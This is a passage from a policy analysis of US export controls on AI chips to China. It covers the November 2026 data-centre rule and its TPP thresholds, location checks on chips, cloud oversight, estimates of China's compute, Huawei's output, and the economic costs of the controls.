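Small orders did not need a licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that each recipient could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s. Large cloud companies could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad, but they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. A company from a capped country could apply for its own authorisation, which, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed, would have given it more than six times the computing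 power the cap allowed for its entire country.

A cap's one real advantage is that nobody has to find out who is using the chips. If only 50,000 H100s can enter a country, smugglers and companies that rent out chips there cannot supply more than 50,000 in total. But the cap would have treated a Polish university and a front company alike. It also gave importers a reason to rush for their country's quota before others used it up. Because the exemption for small orders applied to each recipient, ten companies secretly under the same control could have received a total of 17,000 H100s a year without a licence.

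After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so there is no evidence of how the caps would have worked in practice.

### Counting the computing power that a data centre supplies

The November 2026 rule ties the limit to the customer instead. Under its control on data centres, exporters need a licence once companies from China, Macau and the other embargoed countries get access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, which is the TPP of many chips added together. In H100s, the threshold is

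12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96,

so the 758th chip crosses it. National Law Review gives the equivalents for other chips, except for Rubin, where the figure follows from the TPP of at least 140,000 calculated earlier.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 54,000 | 223 |
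| Rubin | at least 140,000 | at most 86 |

758 H100s would take about five months to provide the 2.8 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3, and about two years to train GPT-4 at 40% of peak speed. The threshold leaves a Chinese company plenty of room for research and for running small models, but very little for training the largest ones. It is less than half the old exemption for small orders, though the two are not strictly comparable because the exemption limited a customer's purchases in a year, while the new threshold applies to the capacity available to certain users.

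WilmerHale explains that BIS adds up all covered companies' access at a data centre. If ten Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at one site, the total of 1,000 puts the data centre over the threshold. BIS also combines capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and work as one, even if they are connected only digitally.

The older control, as BIS now reads it, can still apply below the new threshold of 758 H100s. If a data centre has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to a Chinese company, the exporter would still have needed a licence because that company is using more than half of the capacity. In a data centre with 50,000 H100s, a Chinese customer renting 1,000 is far from the main user but exceeds the new threshold.

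A seller has to find out how the data centre screens its own customers, including whether anyone from the listed countries owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

Holland & Knight report that the control also covers a customer from an unlisted country who trains models for a Chinese company or provides them to one. The seller may therefore have to check who its customer's customers serve.

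The obligation continues after delivery. If a data centre that bought its chips for local customers later rents more than the threshold to Chinese customers, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs authorisation, even if the operator had no part in the original import. Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence. BIS will review applications case by case but, according to Legal 500, has not explained which factors it will consider or what happens to a data centre that applies in time but gets no licence.

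BIS made one exemption based on how chips are used. A data centre may supply any amount of computing power exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, videos or posts that a user sees, as long as someone files a report with BIS. The definition excludes systems that generate new content. The exemption makes sense as policy, since BIS is not trying to stop Chinese online shops from recommending products. But the same chips can train a language model, and nobody can tell from the hardware or its TPP how they are being used. The exemption therefore depends on somebody checking that the customer does nothing else with the chips.

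The rule does not cover chips rented in the United States. The National Law Review points out that chips installed in an American data centre have never been exported, so BIS has no export to license. A Chinese company whose supplier would now need a licence to rent it 1,000 H100s in Malaysia may still be able to rent them in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this. American officials can supervise American data centres more easily, but the rule does not require those data centres to report such customers, so the advantage is theoretical for now.

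The same rule relies on the licences for Malaysia and the four other added countries to counter diversion. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt from these licences but not from the data-centre control. Microsoft, for example, could equip a site in Malaysia without a country licence, but its supplier would still need a licence if the site served too many Chinese customers.

The monthly reports to BIS that replace the country licence list the parties, their ultimate parents, and the TPP and number of the chips, according to National Law Review. BIS would therefore learn more about a large American purchase in Malaysia than about the same purchase in a country outside the licence requirement.

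Exports to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, but the rules are looser. Legal 500 describes a presumption of approval for most shipments there, and no licence requirement if BIS has approved every party in advance. Other governments can also do some of the checking. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use, which would let officials compare the declared chips with the sites' electricity use.

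The rule might not work because its legal basis and its enforcement are both uncertain. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would expand its powers over cloud computing, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale questions whether BIS already has all the authority the rule assumes. The Commerce Department has to enforce the rule, but BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. ChinaTalk considers the rule a strong tool but is unsure whether Commerce will use it.

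### Asking the chip where it is

A location check would let officials detect that a particular chip has left the building, which customer checks and country licences do not. The chip holds a secret key. A trusted server sends it a request that only a chip with this key can answer, and times the reply to work out how far away the chip could be.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server sends a message to a chip and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. In practice, signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take the direct route, so the server has to be fairly close to the chip for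 the response time to give a useful limit on the chip's location.

An owner can delay a chip's answer to the check but cannot speed it up, so a fast answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby, provided that its key is still secret. A slow answer could mean smuggling or just a bad connection, and a chip that does not answer may be broken, switched off or on a network without internet access. If a million chips took part and 1% failed the check in a given month, officials would have 10,000 chips to ask about, which would still be far better than having no idea where to look.

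The technology exists in a basic form. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could use such delays to estimate which country a chip was in, and that it would be available first for Blackwell chips. But installation was optional, and smugglers would not install it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would make location checks a condition for exporting controlled chips and require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. A congressional committee has since recommended that Congress pass it, along with the Remote Access Security Act.

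Location checks suit a narrow rule because they apply only to chips that are already controlled and cost little compared with a chip's $25,000 price. They also raise fewer worries than a remote off switch, since a hacker who broke in would learn where chips are but could not disable a hospital's servers. Their main limitation is that they don't show who is using a chip, so one in Singapore would pass every check even while a company in Shanghai rented it.

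### Whether a rule on data centres is still narrow

Most data centres run ordinary websites and databases, so whether a rule for supervising data centres targets AI chips depends on what it measures. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. A power threshold covers any large data centre, because ordinary servers use electricity too. Aggregate TPP, by contrast, includes only the controlled chips and the listed equipment that contains them, so a data centre with 100,000 ordinary server CPUs and no AI chips has an aggregate TPP of zero.

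As a result, every gap in the definition of a controlled chip is also a gap in the data-centre rule. A data centre with 10,000 gaming cards, each with a TPP of 4,700, would have a total TPP of 47 million, almost four times the threshold. But because the cards are exempt from 3A090, none of that total counts, and a Chinese company could rent all of them to run smaller models. BIS would at least learn that the data centre exists from the proposed notice for bulk purchases of such cards.

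The threshold also becomes stricter with each generation of chips, as the table above shows, because BIS set it as a fixed number. Some of this tightening occurs only because TPP gives chips a higher score for fast 4-bit arithmetic. The 223 Blackwell Ultra chips that reach the threshold do only as much 8-bit work as about 560 H100s. In a few years, a handful of chips might be enough to require a licence, and the rule would then cover small customers whom BIS never meant to include.

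So the rule still covers a narrow range of hardware, but it affects a wider range of people. A German hospital that rents eight H100s to analyse scans has nothing to do with China, yet its cloud company may have to ask who owns and controls the hospital, because the company's supplier must be able to show BIS that somebody checked. Answering is a small nuisance for a hospital, but data centres have many more customers than there are buyers of chips.

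For the new control, BIS could accept a written statement of total TPP from small data centres instead of customer files. A data centre that has fewer than 758 H100s in total, and is not linked to any other, can't exceed the threshold even if every customer is Chinese. The older test for the main user would still apply, but a small data centre can answer that by naming its largest customers.

### Cloud companies as overseers

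Supervising chip use through cloud companies could be more precise than restricting chip sales, mainly because a rental is reversible. Once a chip has been delivered, the government can only try to find it. A cloud company can cut off a customer in minutes, and it can give the same customer 50 chips for medical research while refusing 5,000 for a large training run. It also has a commercial reason to keep recording each customer's use, because it bills for that use.

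Those bills would support a better measure than aggregate TPP, which counts how much capacity customers have but not how long they use it. Suppose one Chinese company rents 700 H100s for a year, and another rents 2,000 for a week. Only the second exceeds the threshold, although the first does about 18 times as much computing (36,400 chip-weeks against 2,000). A rule based on chip-hours would cover the first company instead of the second. Chip-hours would also convert easily into the number of operations in a training run.

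Better records would also help the government see how well its controls work. ChinaTalk argued in April 2026 that even officials who don't want to obstruct anyone need cloud companies to check their customers, because without those checks the government can only guess how much computing power China uses abroad. A reporting duty without a licence requirement would be an easy way to start, and if the figures were small, BIS could choose not to add one.

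A customer can train a model on rented chips, download the weights and run them at home, so cutting off its access later doesn't take away the most valuable product of the rental. BIS's January 2026 conditions for H200s address part of this problem by limiting who may receive the weights of models trained on them. A cloud company that supervises large training runs would have to apply its limits before the runs end. It can often distinguish a training run from ordinary use by the number of chips working in lockstep, without reading the customer's data, but this doesn't show what the model is for.

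The arrangement also relies on companies that earn money from the customers they are supposed to screen. A large American provider has a lot to lose from a violation, and officials can inspect its records, but a small foreign provider may have a single big customer and little else to lose. Megaspeed is a cloud company, so if the suspicions about it are right, a duty to check customers would have relied on the main suspect to do the checking. Customer checks should therefore come with audits by someone the provider does not choose. For providers in countries that do not allow such audits, BIS would have to limit how many chips they can buy instead.

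## Judging what the controls achieve and what they cost

The export controls are supposed to limit China's supply of AI chips, which should leave it with less compute and its developers with weaker models. Any of these steps can fail. A country can replace imported chips with its own, and good engineers can do more with the compute they have. The evidence is also much better for the effect on chips than for the effect on models.

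### What China bought

Chinese customers kept buying from Nvidia for two and a half years after the first controls. Epoch AI estimates that China accounted for 19% of Nvidia's data-centre sales while the A800 and H800 were legal, and about 13% while the H20 was. Sales collapsed in 2025. The United States blocked H20 sales in April and relented in July, but the Chinese authorities then restricted imports. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter ending in July 2025.

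For the H20, the controls mainly affected the quality of the chips China bought. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the combined arithmetic speed of about 220,000 H100s. At $25,000 each, the same money would have bought 720,000 H100s, so Chinese buyers got less than a third of the arithmetic speed they could have had.

$18 billion buys about 1.5 million H20s at roughly $12,000 each. Together they are much better for generating text than 720,000 H100s, because they have two and a half times the memory bandwidth.

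Since the United States opened H200 exports to China to case-by-case review in January 2026, Nvidia has sold fewer of the chips there than many people expected. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that the policy would let China buy just under a million. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia's licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about 2% of its revenue. At $25,000 each, that is about 96,000 chips.

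Nvidia then stopped these shipments without giving a reason. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, adds that the company's forecast for the next quarter includes no data-centre computing revenue from China.

Black market prices are another sign that the controls made chips scarce. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which buyers wouldn't pay if they could easily get the chips legally.

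### How much compute China has

China's compute has grown quickly despite the controls. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies had about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2024 and 1.16 million at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or computing power abroad. These estimates come from a New York Times article quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, a chip industry newsletter.

The later figure fits Epoch AI's own published estimates. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the Chinese share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025. It also estimates that Google owns around 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. 1.16 million H100-equivalents would be 5.8% of that.

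China's compute grew almost fivefold in two years, doubling about every eleven months. But its share of the world's compute fell because companies elsewhere bought chips even faster.

The total depends heavily on what one counts. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's estimate, which also includes rented computing power, is 2.8 million, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, compared with about 10% in China. If the American share was similar at the end of 2025, it came to about 14 million H100-equivalents.

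| Compute around the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of the world's total |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies' own chips, without smuggled ones | 1.16 million | 6% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | about 1.8 million | 9% |
| Everything China can use, including rented chips | about 2.8 million | 14% |
| Chips in the United States | about 14 million | 72% |

The United States had between five and twelve times as much compute as China, depending on the definition. The research firm Bernstein, which Chip Briefing also quotes, put China's compute at around 14% of the American level in 2025, about a sevenfold gap.

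A large gap doesn't prove that the controls caused it. A crude estimate of how much compute China would have had without them applies its 19% share of Nvidia's sales to the total compute of Nvidia's chips. Those chips supply about two thirds of the world's AI compute, or some 13 million H100-equivalents, and 19% of that is about 2.5 million. This is more than twice what Chinese companies legally owned from all manufacturers.

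That calculation may overstate the effect, because some Chinese companies were probably buying early in 2023 for fear of tighter rules. It also treats a share of revenue as a share of computing power. Smuggling and renting have since made up much of the difference, though Chinese companies could have rented chips abroad even without the controls. The controls very probably reduced China's compute, but nobody can confidently say by how much.

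China still has enough compute for very large training runs, though its share of the world's total is falling. Its 1.16 million H100-equivalents could in theory train about eight models the size of Grok 4 at the same time, each in 100 days. The practical number is lower because the chips are split among many companies, and many of the chips are H20s or Chinese chips that are harder to use for training.

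### Why the models are closer than the hardware

Early in 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. Chinese companies have since released stronger models. Singh describes one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, as a major step towards closing the gap between freely downloadable models and the leading proprietary ones.

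A seven-month lag is shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. Suppose training compute kept doubling about every six months, as it did until early 2023, and each country's largest training run was proportional to its total compute. A sevenfold gap would then amount to nearly three doublings, or about 17 months. Even if the gap is only fivefold once rented chips are included, the expected lag is about 14 months.

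Several things could explain the difference. Chinese developers can read published research and learn from American models that are on sale, so they don't have to repeat every failed experiment. American companies use much of their compute to serve customers instead of training models. A shortage of chips also gives engineers a strong reason to waste less compute, as DeepSeek's work with the H800 showed.

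There are also good reasons not to credit the controls with the remaining seven months. American developers were ahead before October 2022. They also have much more money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A shortage of chips may be one cause of that low revenue, because it limits how many customers a company can serve. But Chinese companies might have bought fewer chips than American ones even in a free market.

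The Chinese models were also not a fair test of doing without American chips, because their developers used H800s and, reportedly, Blackwell chips. The seven-month lag is therefore the result of controls with many gaps, and is weak evidence of what controls without those gaps would do.

Individual cases show more clearly how a shortage affects developers. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the two companies could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The failure delayed one of China's best laboratories, but Beijing's campaign for domestic chips may have been as responsible for the delay as the American controls were.

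Chinese chips have become more useful since then, though claims about them should be read carefully. The Wall Street Journal, in an article quoted by Chip Briefing, reports that the technology company Meituan has released a model trained only on Chinese chips. Meituan says the model is comparable to Google's flagship. It is less clear how Chinese chips were used to train DeepSeek's V4, released in preview in April 2026. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, points out that "training" covers both the compute-intensive first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, and later work that takes less compute. Huawei did not specify which stage had used its chips.

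DeepSeek plans to train V5 mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027, according to Singh. If that works, it will be much stronger evidence that a leading Chinese developer can do without Nvidia.

### China's own chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and in 2025 it overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute in China. But it is still a small producer by world standards. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates, with Huawei's output for 2028 limited to what Chinese-made HBM would allow.

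| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute produced in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Compute produced in 2028, in H100-equivalents | about 1 million | nearly 100 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, but those chips provide less than 4% as much compute, measured in H100-equivalents. The H100-equivalents here are based on TPP instead of 8-bit speed, so they are not quite comparable with the ownership figures above, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

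The Ascend 950, Huawei's best chip, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. For 4-bit operations, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend 950. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

Huawei does better on memory. The 950DT, the version of the chip with HBM, has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, half that of Blackwell Ultra. Epoch AI assumes it also costs half as much, about $20,000, so the two chips would offer the same bandwidth per dollar. A Chinese company may therefore lose little by using Huawei's chips to generate text, if it can get enough of them and make the software work.

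Ascend chips are in short supply, mainly because there isn't enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) identified memory as the bottleneck. Before the control on HBM took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks. Epoch AI estimates that this was enough for one to two million Ascend chips and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

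Huawei has adapted its designs to the shortage of HBM. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, half of them the 950PR, which uses no HBM. The 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, slightly less than Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card. Huawei sells it for the first stage of inference, in which the chip reads the user's text and arithmetic speed matters more than bandwidth. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Most of the others with HBM use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smugglers.

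Foreign factories also made many of the processors. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Counting Ascend chips therefore overstates how much AI hardware China could produce alone.

Memory will probably hold Huawei back less over time. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as the Chinese manufacturers CXMT and XMC expand. But Nvidia's compute per gigabyte of memory should rise from 2.7 to 9 times Huawei's. Multiplying the two gives a gap in total compute of nearly 200-fold in 2026 and about 100-fold in 2028, if Huawei has only Chinese HBM.

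The second advantage comes partly from manufacturing. Controls on lithography machines keep SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, from matching TSMC's latest processes. SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

Even in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI projects that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, well below what Nvidia would make in 2028. Such forecasts can be wrong. Epoch AI's earlier article *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reported a target of 400,000 chips for Huawei's 2025 output, half of what Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made. However, much of that output depended on foreign parts, and Huawei can't count on getting as many again.

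Huawei tries to compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks, and it plans a system with 8,192. But in the larger system, data travelling between distant chips has to pass through shared links that may be congested. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia whose Huawei chips provide an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. At the 40% of peak speed assumed earlier, the data centre would take about six months to train Grok 4. It has only 7% of the capacity of the largest American data centre.

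### Did the controls create Huawei's market?

Critics of the controls say that they gave China a motive to build its chip industry faster than it otherwise would have, and there is evidence for this. According to Morgan Stanley figures in the Wall Street Journal article, foreign chips fell from 90% of China's AI chips in 2021 to less than 60% in 2025. Executives at Chinese technology companies told the newspaper that they used to dismiss local chips as hopelessly far behind but now think they can work with them.

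Software may matter even more than sales. Many developers prefer Nvidia because of CUDA, the software programmers use to run AI on Nvidia's chips. CUDA is years ahead of CANN, Huawei's equivalent, and Nvidia improves it partly by learning from the problems of its most demanding customers. Epoch AI points out that the export controls push more work onto Huawei's Ascend chips, so Huawei gets more of this feedback than it would if everybody in China could buy from Nvidia.

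But China's chip industry predates the controls. Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries* dates China's national plan for integrated circuits to 2014. The plan came with a $26.1 billion fund and the goal of leading the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. Huawei released the first version of CANN in 2018, a year before the United States put the company on the Entity List and four years before the controls on AI chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* agrees with an analyst at the research organisation RAND that Chinese governments will keep supporting such industries even if economic growth is weak.

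Beijing's response to looser controls also suggests that American policy is not the only cause of China's drive for self-sufficiency. When the H20 became available again in 2025, the Chinese government restricted it. Tang and Tran report that the government has approved imports selectively, sometimes on condition that the buyer also orders Chinese chips in a ratio of 70 to 30, and has told firms to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary. They see no sign that access to the H200 has slowed the drive for self-sufficiency.

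Even so, Beijing may have adopted this policy because the United States had shown that it could cut off supplies at any time. If so, loosening the controls three years later would not undo their effect. Ren, who leads Huawei's effort, says more than 2,000 companies are working with him to reach over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. So many companies would have been very unlikely to join if American chips had remained freely available.

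Much of the disagreement comes from treating the controls as a single policy. Blocking finished chips gives Huawei customers, while blocking high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking machines limits how many chips Huawei can make for them. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* notes that the Chinese memory maker CXMT can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and argues that access to high-end tools would have greatly improved China's ability to make HBM. The chip controls probably hastened the shift to domestic suppliers, but the controls on tools and memory have kept those suppliers small.

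### Whether to sell China more

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has repeatedly argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. The hope behind the H200 policy was that Chinese companies would keep using American technology. That hope has some basis, because Singh reports that most large Chinese technology companies still rely on Nvidia's CUDA software for training. A developer with years of code written for Nvidia's chips can't easily switch.

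The Institute for Progress replies that Huawei can't make nearly enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so American exports would add to China's compute instead of displacing Chinese products. It also estimates that Chinese laboratories with H100-generation chips could build training supercomputers as capable as American ones for 50% more money, and expects the Chinese government to cover part of the difference. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, the former Biden administration official, also argues for keeping the controls.

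For about the next two years, the advocates of tighter control have the better argument. As long as a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's production, it can sell every chip it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market. That could change by the end of the decade, when Chinese factories may have enough HBM and Huawei would need customers to choose its chips over Nvidia's. The argument for keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's CUDA software would then be stronger, but it depends on Beijing letting them buy Nvidia's chips.

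Tang and Tran are more worried that the United States has not decided what it wants. It could be trying to cap China's capabilities, slow their growth or influence the conditions under which they develop, and each aim calls for a different rule and a different measure of success. Recent policy supports their criticism. In less than two years, the government barred the H20, allowed it again, approved the much faster H200 and then tightened the rules on renting chips. These changes give Chinese companies good reason to prefer a worse chip from a reliable supplier, even while American chips are legal.

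Chinese officials have long accused the United States of stretching national security to hold back their country's development. China's own import restrictions show that its government also regards dependence on foreign chips as a security risk. But they don't mean it thinks Chinese chips are good enough. It has allowed some foreign purchases, and the Wall Street Journal reports that Chinese companies still use hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips to keep up with American rivals. A Huawei executive's claim that Chinese chip firms have largely overcome the American restrictions is hard to reconcile with this continued reliance on Nvidia, or with Huawei's 4%.

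### What the controls cost

The clearest losses are write-downs such as Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge for the H20. AMD warned in April 2025 that the restriction on its MI308 could cost it up to $800 million. These are large sums, but Nvidia's profit in the quarter to October 2026 was $65.3 billion.

Lost sales are harder to estimate. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in that quarter was $107.6 billion. If China had still accounted for 13% of that, it would have spent about $14 billion instead of $2.4 billion, a difference of $11.6 billion a quarter, or about $46 billion a year.

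That is probably far more than Nvidia lost. Nvidia can make only as many chips as its suppliers of memory and packaging allow, and other customers have bought nearly everything it could produce, so a chip it could not sell in China usually went to someone else. The loss would be much larger if demand elsewhere fell, because Nvidia would then have unsold chips and no access to a market it once dominated. Nvidia would also lose more if Huawei used its protected home market to become a serious competitor abroad.

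Some of the costs fall on countries the controls don't target. HeadTopics' *Nvidia Q3 Sales Hit $115.8B as Huang Scandal Triggers US Chip Policy* cites a Bloomberg figure of about $49 billion in loans against data centres in South-East Asia over the past three years. To repay the loans, many of these data centres need Nvidia's chips and Chinese customers, and the November 2026 rule threatens their access to both. South Korean memory makers lose Chinese customers for HBM, though the worldwide shortage makes it easy to find other buyers.

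Compliance takes little work for a large chip designer, about 19 hours of paperwork for BIS's approval, but it could burden people who rent chips. Tang and Tran describe how a developer might split a large job among ten clusters to stay below a threshold. To catch this, a regulator might have to lower the threshold tenfold. That would reduce the November rule's threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP to the equivalent of about 76 H100s, or ten ordinary servers. Cloud companies might also have to compare customers' payments, identities and working hours to find accounts controlled by the same developer. Most of the customers they checked would be researchers and businesses doing nothing wrong.

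### What a control on every processor would put at risk

The same controls on all processors would cost much more and add little. AI chips bring in about half of the semiconductor industry's revenue, so the other half is worth roughly $500 billion a year. If China bought 27% of that, its share of Intel's revenue in 2023, those sales would be worth $135 billion a year. This figure overstates the sales that a rule on processors would block, because the total also includes memory, sensors and other parts. But unlike Nvidia, the makers of ordinary chips could not count on booming demand elsewhere to replace their lost sales in China.

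Many of these chips leave China again in phones and computers that factories there build for the whole world, so American officials would have to license processors on their way to ordinary consumers in Europe or the United States. Routinely refusing licences would stop production, while routinely approving them would mainly cause delays, as the computer controls of the 1990s did.

Broader controls would also give China more ways to retaliate. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply, so a broad conflict would hurt it more. But Americans also buy from China. The Financial Times, quoted by Chip Briefing, reports that Apple has asked for the White House's approval to use CXMT's memory chips because of the current shortage.

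A rule covering all computing hardware would gain the United States little, because the additional hardware it denied China is poorly suited to large-scale training. It would also give every Chinese maker of CPUs and phone processors the kind of protected market that Huawei now has for AI chips, and those makers would not face the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that limits Huawei's output.
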